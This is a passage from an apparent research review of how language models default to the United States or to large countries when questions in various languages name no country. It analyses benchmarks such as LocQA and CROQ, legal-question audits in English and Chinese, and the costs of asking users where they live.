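This gap is common. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some checked only the languages where a judge is least likely to fail. One team built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The only sub-Saharan African languages covered are Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, so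 the 33 papers provide no evidence about how judges perform in Hausa or Amharic.

LLM judges can be inconsistent across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used five sets of tasks, each with the same content in several languages. The sets covered 25 languages in all. They gave five models the correct answers in every language of a set and asked them to judge whether each answer was correct or to rate it from 1 to 5. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It was especially poor in low-resource languages.

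These results probably exaggerate the danger for CROQ, because finding the word "Nigeria" in an answer is easier than grading a summary. Kappa can also be low when a judge is nearly always right, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement. Fu and Liu found that GPT-3.5 was correct 98% of the time on one set of questions, but its kappa was only 0.14.

CROQ used only GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and a second judge would have been a useful check. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their evaluation with GPT-5-mini in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two sets of scores for American bias correlated at 0.99. They checked 80 judgements by hand, fewer than CROQ did, and found 92% agreement.

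An error rate of a few percent could not explain the 34-point gap between the German and Russian shares. Hausa's position is far less certain, because without a hand check we cannot tell how many of its 3,270 missing answers really lacked a country.

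## Which country a model assumes when a factual question names none

When a factual question names no country, models often include the American answer even if the user writes in another language. In LocQA, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses to non-English questions. If a model had answered for one of the language's own countries, chosen at random, its answer would have matched the American one only 26% of the time. Most of the responses that account for this difference also included a correct local answer.

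In LocQA, the model receives only a question, without CROQ's instruction to choose a place, and the questions are about facts instead of customs. Many of LocQA's 32 models are also newer and larger than CROQ's eight. They include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The newest of these date from November 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

### The questions and the answer key

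Mor-Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, presented LocQA in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They started with about a dozen example questions. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions and looked up the correct answer for each country, and a second annotator checked every translation and answer.

More than half of the 44 questions are about the state and the country, including the national currency, the type of electric plug and the shape of a stop sign. Nine are about language, including the standard word order and the longest word in the dictionary. Five are about holidays and the calendar, three are about law, and three are about leisure and culture.

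The translations had to leave the country unspecified. Under the guidelines, for example, annotators had to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament" rather than "Knesset", which would have implied Israel. They also had to avoid phrases like "your country", because the questions were meant for a language model and not for a person living in a particular country.

The answer key has 2,156 entries, one for each question in each of 49 language-country pairs. The pairs cover 46 countries, because the United States, Canada and Switzerland each appear under two languages. An entry can record that a question has no answer, such as how many terms a prime minister may serve in the United States.

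A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each response with the answers for that language's countries and with the American answer. It records each of these answers that the response presents as correct. It is supposed to leave out the American answer if the response mentions it only for contrast, as in "unlike in the US".

### The US score

LocQA's measure of American bias, here called the US score, is the observed frequency of the American answer minus its expected frequency. Take a language with *n* countries and a set of *Q* questions. Let *u* be 1 if the response to a question contains the American answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let *m* be the number of the language's countries where the American answer is correct. Then

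US score = Σ *u* / *Q* − Σ (*m* / *n*) / *Q*.

The fraction *m* / *n* is the probability that a country drawn at random from the language's list has the same answer as the United States. A model that always drew a country this way and gave only that country's answer would therefore score about 0.

The table shows four questions in Indonesian, a language LocQA pairs with Indonesia and Malaysia. The responses are invented. The drinking age given for Malaysia, 21, applies to non-Muslims.

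| Question | American answer | Indonesia | Malaysia | Response | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal drinking age | 21 | 21 | 21 | "21" | 1 | 1 |
| Currency | Dollar | Rupiah | Ringgit | "Rupiah" | 0 | 0 |
| Dialling code | +1 | +62 | +60 | "+62 for Indonesia, +1 for the US" | 1 | 0 |
| Electric plug | A, B | C, F | G | "C or F" | 0 | 0 |

The American answer appears in two of the four responses, so the observed frequency is 0.5. Subtracting the expected frequency of 0.25 gives a US score of 0.25. The subtraction cancels out the drinking age, so the whole score comes from the dialling code, where the model gave the correct Indonesian code and added the American one.

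Mor-Lan and colleagues calculate the score separately for each of the 11 languages other than English, then average the results with equal weight so that Spanish, with 20 countries, doesn't dominate. The average over all models was 0.24. Falcon 3 scored about 0, and Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.42.

The score varied a good deal by topic.

| Topic | American answer observed | Expected | US score |
|---|---|---|---|
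| State and country | 41% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Language | 69% | 46% | 0.23 |
| Holidays and calendar | 67% | 47% | 0.20 |
| Leisure and culture | 38% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Law | 59% | 54% | 0.05 |

Questions about the state and the country account for about two-thirds of the overall score because there are so many of them. If each topic had equal weight, the average would fall from 0.24 to 0.17.

The score for questions about language probably doesn't show a lean toward the United States. The American answer to "What is the longest word in the dictionary?" is an English word, and the answer would be much the same for Britain or Australia. A model that gives it to someone writing in German has assumed the wrong language, but it hasn't necessarily assumed that the user is American.

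### Whether the American answer replaces the local one

Mor-Lan and colleagues sort responses that contain the American answer by the reason it appears. The largest category, at 17.5% of responses, is intrusion, in which the model gives a correct local answer and adds the American one. In another 8.7%, which they call selection, the model chooses an answer that fits the United States and only some of the countries where the language is spoken, such as "911" in Spanish.

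In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one (erasure), as with the French question about the constitution. Another 1.4% made explicit comparisons with the United States. In the remaining 16% or so, the American answer was also the correct local one, as with the Indonesian drinking age.

Intrusion and erasure add up to 24%, the whole gap between the observed 50% and the expected 26%. If the categories work as their definitions suggest, models gave American answers that are valid in at least one of the language's countries about as often as they would by choosing at random, and the excess consists of American answers that are wrong for all of them. Nearly three-quarters of those wrong answers came with a correct local answer.

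The US score treats the two cases alike. In the Indonesian example, the score would still be 0.25 if the model had answered the dialling question with only "+1". That answer would mislead the user. The response that listed both codes would at worst be slightly longer than necessary, and it might be better for a user who is travelling.

A complete list of answers can even earn a high score. Suppose a model answers the Spanish question about the currency by listing the currencies of all 20 countries that LocQA pairs with Spanish. The list includes the dollar, which three of those countries use (the United States, Ecuador and El Salvador), so the observed value is 1. The expected value is 0.15, or 0.2 if the key also counts Panama. A complete and correct answer therefore adds at least 0.8 to the sum for Spanish. The same problem affects every Spanish question that has an American answer, since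 a complete list always contains it.

The expected frequency assumes one country per response, but a model can name several, and the published results suggest that this affects the score substantially. When Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the increase in valid answers per question correlated at 0.95 with the increase in the US score. Across models, the score also correlated at 0.80 with the share of responses in which the judge found any listed answer. A score near 0, like Falcon 3's, could therefore mean that a model localizes well or that it rarely gives any listed answer.

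Responses that contain none of the listed answers also lower the average. They made up 11% of responses in English and 28% in Hebrew. Excluding them would raise the frequency of the American answer from 50% to roughly 61%. The score therefore overstates how often the United States displaces the user's country and understates how often the United States comes up when a model gives a concrete answer.

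Mor-Lan and colleagues would reply that a list is not neutral if the United States is always on it. They argue that instruction-tuned models offer several options to be helpful and use the United States as the standard point of comparison. This is plausible, and the Korean response that listed +82, +1 and +81 looks like an example. But LocQA can't test whether models add American answers more often than those of other foreign countries, because its judge checks only for the American answer and those of the language's own countries. It would not have recorded the Japanese code in the Korean response.

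Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated the test with the country in the prompt, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" They then calculated what share of the errors were the American answer. This share was higher for more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those that were right more than 70% of the time. They conclude that the American default persists as models improve.

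The correlation is about shares of errors, though, not the number of wrong American answers. Suppose one model is wrong on 40% of questions and gives the American answer in 10% of those cases, while a better model is wrong on 10% of questions and gives the American answer in 30% of those cases. The better model has the higher share, but it gives a wrong American answer to only 3% of all questions, compared with 4% for the other model. The result does show that ignorance is not the only cause. If models gave the American answer only as a guess when they didn't know the local one, one would expect it to make up a smaller share of errors in models that know more.

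### Countries that share a language

Most Spanish speakers who ask for the emergency number are outside the United States, but a model still has to choose among Mexico, Spain, Argentina and many other countries. LocQA measures this choice with the regional score, which is a country's observed share of matches divided by its expected share.

The expected share again comes from drawing one country at random. If *m* of a language's *n* countries have the same answer as Germany, a random draw matches Germany with probability *m* / *n*. Germany's weight is the sum of *m* over all questions, and its expected share is that weight divided by the total weight of all the countries.

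LocQA includes three countries for German. A model asked in German about the currency and the dialling code might answer "euro" and "+49".

| | Germany | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the same currency | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Countries with the same dialling code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected share | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Matches in the two responses | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observed share | 67% | 33% | 0% |
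| Regional score | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0 |

The answer "euro" counts as correct for Austria, although the model presumably assumed Germany. Mor-Lan and colleagues score a whole model by taking the average distance from 1, which is 0.63 here, and then averaging over the eight languages that have more than one country.

In Spanish, models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States, and favoured South Africa, New Zealand and Australia least.

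Countries with more speakers tended to score higher. The best fit was logarithmic and accounted for 41% of the variation in scores between countries (R² = 0.41), compared with 14% for a straight line. On the logarithmic fit, a country with ten times as many speakers scores 0.19 higher, and one with twice as many scores about 0.06 higher. Mexico has about 13 times the population of Honduras, so the fit predicts that it scores roughly 0.2 higher.

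Mor-Lan and colleagues call models "demographic probability engines" based on this result. That seems too strong for a fit that leaves 59% of the variation unexplained. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has one of the largest French-speaking populations in the world, yet it is under-represented in the models' answers. Spain has slightly fewer people than Colombia, but only Spain is among the countries the researchers single out as over-represented. They note that Western countries score well, but did not test whether wealth or the amount of text about a country would predict the scores better than population does.

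Models' knowledge may help explain Spain's position. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes LatamQA, a test with more than 26,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from Wikipedia articles. Models knew Spain's culture better than Latin America's, and most did better on some Latin American countries than on others. The questions don't let the model choose a country, so this is only indirect evidence about defaults. Still, a model trained on more text about Spain will probably produce facts about Spain more easily.

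Population does not fully explain which countries models name in CROQ. When prompted in Arabic, they often chose Egypt, the most populous Arab country, but Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report that they also frequently chose Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, even though the Emirates has far fewer people than Algeria or Morocco.

Some of the link with population may come from how the questions were worded. Under the guidelines, annotators were to use the most populous country's wording when a phrase differed between dialects and no version was more official. A model could infer the country from that wording and answer accordingly, which would be reasonable and not a bias. It is hard to tell how many of the 44 questions this affected.

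The regional score also has a problem with lists. Suppose the model in the German example had given both currencies and all three dialling codes. Each country would have two matches, a third of the total, but the scores would be 0.89 for Germany and Austria and 1.33 for Switzerland. Switzerland would look favoured only because the other two don't share its currency. Among the 20 countries paired with Spanish, the United States probably has many answers that few of the others share, so complete lists would inflate its score there.

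A regional score of 1 gives Uruguay the same weight as Mexico, but a fair model might not. Mexico has around a quarter of the Spanish speakers in these 20 countries, so a model trying to guess where a user lives should name it much more often than one time in 20. By that standard, models may favour large countries too little. Naming large countries more often would make users in Uruguay worse off, which is a good argument for asking the user instead of guessing.

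The topics that trigger the two biases seem to differ. Leisure and culture had a low US score but by far the largest regional deviation, at 0.69, while the other topics ranged from 0.05 to 0.23. I would put little weight on this because the group has only three questions, which ask whether the national football team has ever won the World Cup, how many children the average family has, and what the retirement age is.

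### Reconciling LocQA with CROQ

At first sight, CROQ shows a much weaker American default than LocQA. In CROQ's 23 languages other than English, models made about 68 references per 100 prompts to the prompt language's own countries and only 4 to the United States. In LocQA, the American excess was 24 per 100 responses. CROQ also found that models named Japan more often than any other foreign country, including the United States.

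Much of the difference in size comes from counting American answers that accompany local ones. Without these intrusions, LocQA's excess falls to the 6.5% of responses in which the American answer replaced the local one. CROQ includes all of LocQA's 11 non-English languages except Hebrew and Italian. In the nine shared languages, the counts published by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues add up to 5,678 references to the United States across 95,040 prompts, or 6.0 per 100. The close match is partly luck, since the questions and models differ and a reference in CROQ can also accompany a local one. But it suggests that the United States displaces the user's likely country at a similar, fairly low rate in both tests.

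The instruction to choose a place explains why intrusion is much more visible in LocQA. A model that receives only the question can hedge by listing several countries, but one that has to choose usually names a country where people speak the prompt's language instead of the United States. Wang and Suresh saw this effect directly on legal questions, where English responses often stayed non-specific until the instructions required a single answer.

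Japan's lead in CROQ doesn't contradict LocQA, because LocQA could not have detected it. LocQA's judge checks for Japanese answers only when the question is in Japanese. LocQA's US score also leaves out English, the language other than Japanese in which CROQ's models named Japan most often.

The type of question probably matters too. Japan may be a good example for a question about traditional dances, but "What is the national currency?" sounds like a question about the user's own country, so a model has little reason to answer with the yen unless the user writes in Japanese. CROQ's results are consistent with this, with the United States ahead of Japan on geography and the economy but behind it on food and the arts.

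LocQA's low US score of 0.07 on leisure and culture fits this pattern but is weak evidence for it. LocQA's questions about the retirement age and the average number of children have little in common with CROQ's questions about festivals or food. The US score for law is even lower, at 0.05, so low scores are not limited to cultural topics.

Some evidence for English comes from questions that people really asked. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three widely used models' responses to 3,077 English requests for information, collected from chatbot logs and a survey. Defaulting to an American perspective was among the four most frequent failures. More than a third of the requests for information in the logs concerned sensitive matters such as health, money or law, where the answer often depends on the country. The answer to "What is financial aid?", for instance, differs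 between the United States and Britain.

This result doesn't show whether models default to the United States in general or favor countries where the prompt's language is official, because in English both tendencies lead to the United States. It does suggest that the preference for Japan in CROQ's English results is a poor predictor of answers to everyday requests, which more often resemble LocQA's questions than a request to pick a place and describe its customs.

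CROQ's questions are about customs and force the model to choose a place, while LocQA's are about facts and allow a free response. Nobody seems to have tested the other two combinations in many languages, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the questions and how much from the instruction. Testing the same models on LocQA's questions with "Choose yourself the place" added, and on CROQ's without it, would settle most of this.

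## Legal and administrative questions asked in English and Chinese

LocQA has only three questions about law, and the models it tested could list several countries instead of choosing one. Wang and Suresh asked only about law and public administration, and varied how strongly their instructions called for a single answer. Without such instructions, about 24% of answers to English prompts used American rules, and 51% of answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. When the instructions demanded one answer, these figures rose to 74.5% and 53.3%.

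### The prompts and the labels

The 60 prompts are short noun phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". They cover topics such as taxes, labour, health care, civil rights and data protection. Wang and Suresh checked the range of topics against legal datasets and documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They then removed any names of countries, statutes or agencies from the prompts, and a bilingual researcher wrote matching versions in English and Mandarin Chinese.

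Four of the seven models come from American companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions, giving 2,520 answers in total. The conditions differed in the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. The researchers used no system prompt in one condition, told the model to be helpful, direct and concise in another, and told it to give only its "single best response" in the third.

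A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers without knowing which model had written them, and recorded the country whose rules each answer mainly used. An answer about the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American even if it never mentioned the United States. Answers that compared countries without settling on one counted as "multiple", and answers that gave only general principles counted as "generic". A second person relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125. Cohen's kappa, the two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.78.

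Human labels avoid the doubts about judge models that affect CROQ. However, the annotator could see each prompt's language, which may have influenced some borderline decisions between "generic" and "China".

### Results with and without pressure to choose

The table leaves out the "helpful" condition, which mostly resembled the condition with no added prompt.

| System prompt | Developers | Prompt language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country | Multiple | Generic |
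|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | American | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| None added | American | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| None added | Chinese | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| None added | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| One answer only | American | English | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
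| One answer only | American | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 39.6% |
| One answer only | Chinese | English | 81.1% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| One answer only | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

In English, requiring a single answer roughly tripled the share of responses that used American rules. Most of the comparisons and generic explanations disappeared, usually replaced by American rules. The Chinese-built models used American rules even more often than the American-built ones did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models favour their developers' own country.

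American-built models used the rules of another country or region in 21% of these English answers. The topics may explain part of this. The United States has no national value-added tax, for example, and a prompt about personal data protection could easily lead a model to use European Union law.

For questions asked in Chinese, pressing models to give "only one answer" raised the share of answers that gave Chinese rules from 42.9% to 58.8% for American-built models but lowered it from 61.7% to 46.1% for Chinese-built ones. The Chinese-built models seldom switched to another country's rules. Instead, their share of generic answers rose from 18% to 47%, since a model can comply by stating one general principle.

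Brevity seems a likelier cause of the lower share than pressure to give a single answer. The instruction to be helpful and concise, which doesn't demand a single answer, produced the same 46.1%, and a short answer has less room for the names of agencies and laws that would mark it as Chinese. Comparing answer lengths would test this.

CROQ's preference for Japan doesn't show up in these results. Even when models had to choose, only 16% of English answers and 1% of Chinese answers used the rules of any single place other than the United States or China.

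### The language gap

Wang and Suresh measure the effect of language with two differences. Write *p*(China | Chinese) for the share of Chinese prompts that lead to Chinese rules, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

China gap = *p*(China | Chinese) − *p*(China | English)

US gap = *p*(US | English) − *p*(US | Chinese).

For American-built models with no added prompt, the China gap is 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean the language made no difference.

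| Developers | System prompt | China gap (95% interval) | US gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | None added | 42.5 (17.1 to 65.0) | 28.3 (17.1 to 40.4) |
| American | Helpful | 44.6 (15.0 to 70.8) | 28.7 (10.8 to 47.5) |
| American | One answer only | 57.9 (20.4 to 84.6) | 69.6 (55.8 to 81.7) |
| Chinese | None added | 53.9 (42.2 to 66.1) | 15.0 (5.6 to 24.4) |
| Chinese | Helpful | 44.4 (27.2 to 60.6) | 17.2 (8.3 to 27.2) |
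| Chinese | One answer only | 45.6 (18.9 to 75.0) | 75.6 (66.7 to 84.4) |

Wang and Suresh calculated the intervals with a bootstrap. They drew models and prompts at random from the ones they had tested, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gaps. They did this 5,000 times and reported the range that held the middle 95% of results, which was above zero for every gap.

Many of the intervals are wide because there are so few models. With three Chinese-built models, one draw in nine consists of the same model three times, so the ends of an interval fall close to the results of single models. Wang and Suresh also recalculated the gaps leaving out one model at a time. Those figures imply that, when models had to give one answer, the China gaps for the three Chinese-built models were 18, 42 and 77 points. The interval for the three together runs from 18.9 to 75.0, which describes these models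 well but gives little information about a fourth.

Both gaps were positive in all seven models under all three system prompts. If the direction of a gap were random, it would match the prediction in all seven models only once in 128 tries. The sizes of the gaps were much less consistent. Leaving out one of the American-built models raises that group's China gap under pressure from 57.9 to 76.7 points. That model must therefore have used Chinese rules for only one more prompt in Chinese than in English, out of 60, which is a negligible gap.

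The American-built models also differed from each other in English, with GPT-5.4 using American rules in 25% of its answers across the three conditions and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%. The choice of topics mattered less, since leaving out any one group of topics changed the gaps by less than five points.

### How far the results reach

Some prompts contain clues to a country besides their language. The English ones use American spelling and vocabulary, such as "labor unions", where a British or Australian user would probably write "trade unions". The Chinese ones use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One also uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the mainland term for the review of official decisions, which is called *suyuan* in Taiwan. A model that responds with American or mainland Chinese rules is partly, and reasonably, following these clues. Repeating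 the test with British spelling and traditional characters would show how much the clues affect the answers.

Wang and Suresh do not claim that language alone causes the gaps. Companies may add hidden instructions to the models they serve online, including instructions about the user's location. The translations may also differ in ways that affect the answers. An audit of two languages can't show whether Spanish or Arabic, each official in many countries, would produce the same pattern.

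Real questions are also longer than noun phrases. Someone who asks whether an employer can cancel a holiday will often mention a city, a currency or a type of contract, and any of these would narrow down the country. The audit's percentages therefore apply to questions with almost no context, and don't show how often users in general get the wrong country's rules.

### Who gets the wrong rules

Speakers of a minority language face the same risk as migrants and international students. A Hungarian speaker in Romania, for example, might ask in Hungarian about a pension. People who have recently moved are especially likely to miss a mistake, because they often don't know the local agencies and terms that would reveal it.

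English speakers outside the United States have a related problem. Wang and Suresh cite an article in *CanadianSME*, a small-business magazine, about accountants correcting AI advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. According to the UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), chatbots' answers about the law are often based heavily on American law. People without a lawyer may have no other source of advice and can rarely check what a chatbot tells them. The guidance lists American spelling and unfamiliar American citations among the signs that someone used AI to prepare a court document.

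The Australian Taxation Office likewise warns that AI tools may draw on tax law from outside Australia. Taxpayers remain responsible for their returns even when an AI tool causes a mistake, and bad advice can lead to penalties. These official warnings don't show how often such mistakes happen.

The most direct evidence that changing a prompt's language can make a model answer about the wrong country comes from the 2024 American election. Dugdale, Palta and Olavarría asked five models 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask, in English and in Spanish (*AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, 2024). The English answers were about American elections, while the Spanish answers were often about elections in Latin America or Spain.

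One question was "What does it mean if I'm a federal only voter?" The term refers to Arizona voters who haven't proved their citizenship and can vote only in federal elections. When the question was in Spanish, Llama 3 described how voting works in Mexico, and Claude 3 Opus told the user to contact the election authorities in "your country or region", with Mexico and Venezuela as examples. Claude's reply doesn't help an Arizona voter, but it does make clear that the answer depends on the country. When the question was in English, both models discussed the United States but still explained the term incorrectly.

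Dugdale and colleagues don't report how many answers were about the wrong country. Their error rates, 52% in Spanish and 43% in English, don't measure this because they include broken links and mistakes about American elections. All five models are also more than two years old.

A larger study found a wider gap in quality, this time between English and Spanish answers, but it is not evidence that models answered for the wrong country. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten American states. On ordinary voter questions, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Most of the decline came from incomplete or vague answers, which might leave out a deadline or an accepted form of identification.

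De la Fuente and colleagues named the state in each prompt, as in "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and set the query's location to that state. The models therefore did not have to guess the country, and the researchers report no answers about foreign elections. Even with the state specified, only 42% of Spanish answers to the question about voting by mail were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

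Wojciech Pichowicz, of the University Clinical Hospital in Wrocław, and his colleagues tested how 29 mental health chatbots responded to a user at risk of suicide, though they did not compare languages. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for the wrong country, according to the science magazine Scienceline. The news service Science in Poland reports that many listed American numbers when the user gave no location. Even after the user named a country, only slightly more than half gave the right local number.

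None of these studies followed people who acted on an answer. It is reasonable to infer that an answer about the wrong country could keep someone from getting a benefit, voting or reaching help, but no one has measured how often this happens.

### What each remedy costs the user

When it is unclear which country a question concerns, a model can ask, state which country it is assuming, or outline the rules in several countries. Wang and Suresh recommend each approach for different situations and leave user testing to later studies.

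*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has users select a location after they ask a question, so that it can find the applicable law. The system then asks about other missing facts before it gives any advice.

The case for asking users where they live is that people often don't know which facts matter. In a small pilot for *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates looked at a real civil case for two minutes and then wrote from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%. These details were about the dispute, not the country, but someone who doesn't realize that a rule varies by country is unlikely to mention where they live.

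Models have rarely asked for clarification without being told to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because they named no region, such as one about the start date of a television show that aired on different days in the United States and Britain. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when the models simply had to answer, they asked a clarifying question at most about 5% of the time. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may well ask more often.

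The same models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so if they had asked for clarification whenever they suspected ambiguity, they would have asked users many needless questions. Wang and Suresh had no separate label for replies that asked for a location, so their labels don't show how often the newer models they tested did this.

Answering a question or two doesn't seem to bother people much, but may make them less careful afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations then broke a requirement participants had in front of them, such as a deadline.

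People who had answered questions were more satisfied, and few found the questions a burden. They spent less time reviewing the response (55 seconds against 81) and accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They were most likely to accept a fault in something the assistant had asked about. By analogy, a user who has just told a chatbot "Canada" may be especially unlikely to check that the rules it gives are Canadian.

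These figures allow a rough estimate of when asking is worth it. Let *w* be the share of answers that use the wrong country's rules and *f* the share that are faulty for some other reason. Without a question, users accept faulty answers at a rate of 0.39(*w* + *f*). If asking removes every wrong-country answer and leaves the other faults as they were, the rate becomes 0.52*f*. Asking is better when

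0.39(*w* + *f*) > 0.52*f*, or *w* > *f* / 3.

If 30% of answers have other faults, asking users for their country helps when more than 10% of answers would otherwise have used the wrong country's rules. This estimate assumes that people treat legal answers like travel plans and notice a wrong country about as often as a missed deadline. Both assumptions are uncertain, but the estimate suggests that asking is worthwhile for a Spanish speaker in Arizona and may not be for a Japanese speaker, whose country a model can usually guess.

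Stating the assumed country makes less work for users. A user in the United States who reads "This assumes you live in the United States" gets the answer at once, and a user in Ireland has to write one more message. But the user has to notice the sentence and realize that it matters, so it should come at the start of the answer, as Wang and Suresh recommend.

Listing several countries saves the extra message but makes the answer longer, and the user's country may still be missing. This can work for a simple fact such as an emergency number, where waiting for a reply could be dangerous. It is better to ask which country the user means when a question in Spanish is about unfair dismissal, since it might concern any of 20 countries. A list that long would leave little room for deadlines and exceptions, the kind of detail that Spanish-speaking voters were already missing in the 2026 election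 study.

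## Named people and things, and attitudes toward countries

The language of a prompt also affects which foods, books and people models mention. Just as models often name countries where people speak that language, they often mention foods, books and people from those countries. Attitudes toward countries follow a different pattern. Models usually answer more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, but the languages of countries with a free press have little or no such effect. Two studies found that changing the language hardly affected attitudes.

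### Linking foods, books and songs to countries

A text about dinner can point to Korea by mentioning kimchi, even if it never names the country. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to count such clues in 13 languages. They asked seven models for short texts about food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. One neutral prompt was "Write a short text (around 50 words) about a person having dinner". A second version named one of 19 countries or regions, as in "a person from Spain", and a third used a first name common in one of them, such as Juan. Each model answered each prompt 500 times.

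GPT-4o-mini first extracts the relevant items from each text and labels how specific they are. For food, the levels from most to least specific are a particular dish (Kung Pao chicken), a type of dish (stir-fry), an ingredient (onion) and a class of ingredients (vegetable). A program then searches Wikidata for each item's name, or any alternative name, in the prompt language, then in English if that fails. Each Wikidata entry has one identifier for all languages, so the Chinese and English names for Kung Pao chicken lead to the same entry.

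Some names fit several entries. "Lemon", for example, is both a fruit and a film. The program therefore follows links such as "instance of" and "subclass of" from each candidate to broader categories, and keeps a candidate that leads to a relevant category such as food. It then retrieves the item's country of origin or, for books and music, the nationality of the author or performer.

Zhao and colleagues calculate four measures from these items. Granularity is their average level of detail, and diversity is the number of different items. Cultural specificity is the share of items that come from a given country, normally the one that the prompt indicates. Consensus shows how far two prompt languages lead to the same items. If *A* and *B* are the sets of Wikidata entries that a model mentions in the two languages, then

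consensus = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

A model that mentions 30 dishes in each language, with 10 in common, scores 10 / 50 = 0.2.

An item's origin is an imperfect guide to where a text is set. Pizza, for example, counts as Italian even when the person eating it could be in Hamburg.

### How the items change with the prompt language

With neutral prompts, the smaller of two Llama models often mentioned items from a country where people speak the prompt language, such as Chinese items in Chinese and Turkish items in Turkish. Items from China, Italy and the United States also appeared in other languages. This is close to what CROQ found for countries, except that Japan doesn't stand out. The topics may explain which countries recur, since Italian food and American music are common in much of the world.

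Naming the country in the prompt usually raised the share of items from that country, and using a first name typical of the country raised it less. The gains were largest in English for nearly all countries and models, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the amount of English training text. Part of the difference may be that the share starts lower in English. A neutral prompt in Turkish already produces many Turkish items, so adding "from Turkey" can't raise their share as much as it can in English.

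Prompting in a country's own language also produced slightly more variety, with an average of 26.5 different items, compared with 23.6 in other languages. There were many exceptions, and variety could be extremely low even in the country's own language. For example, English prompts about Americans and books led to *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts.

How specific the items were depended much more on the prompt language than on the country. Most models mentioned more specific items in Chinese than in English or Turkish, whichever country the text was about. This could reflect how Chinese speakers describe food and clothing, or how well the models write each language, but it has little to do with a preference for China.

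Consensus ranged from 0.11 for Mistral 7B to 0.21 for Llama 3.3 70B, and the three largest models all scored about 0.2. For two sets of equal size, a score of 0.2 means they share about a third of their items. Prompt language therefore affects which items a model mentions even when the prompt indicates the country. Some of the disagreement is presumably due to chance, since two batches of answers in the same language would differ too.

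Zhao and colleagues also found that models don't always reply in the language of the prompt. Mistral often answered in English, and Qwen answered in Chinese up to 80% of the time. They fixed this by telling both models which language to use. Unless researchers check for this, they could mistake an effect of the reply's language for an effect of the prompt's language.

MAKIEval leaves out Hausa and Yoruba, which were originally planned, because the open models' texts in these languages often had nothing to do with the prompt. It therefore provides no evidence about languages like Hausa or Assamese, for which CROQ's own-country shares are high when missing answers are excluded.

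### Pooling answers from several languages

If a model names different people in different languages, asking in several languages should produce a more varied list. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*. They write several versions of a question, each in a different language and with a cultural cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant". The model answers each version separately, and another model translates the answers into English and combines them. A more detailed cue also gives the assistant a name, a birthplace and a favourite food.

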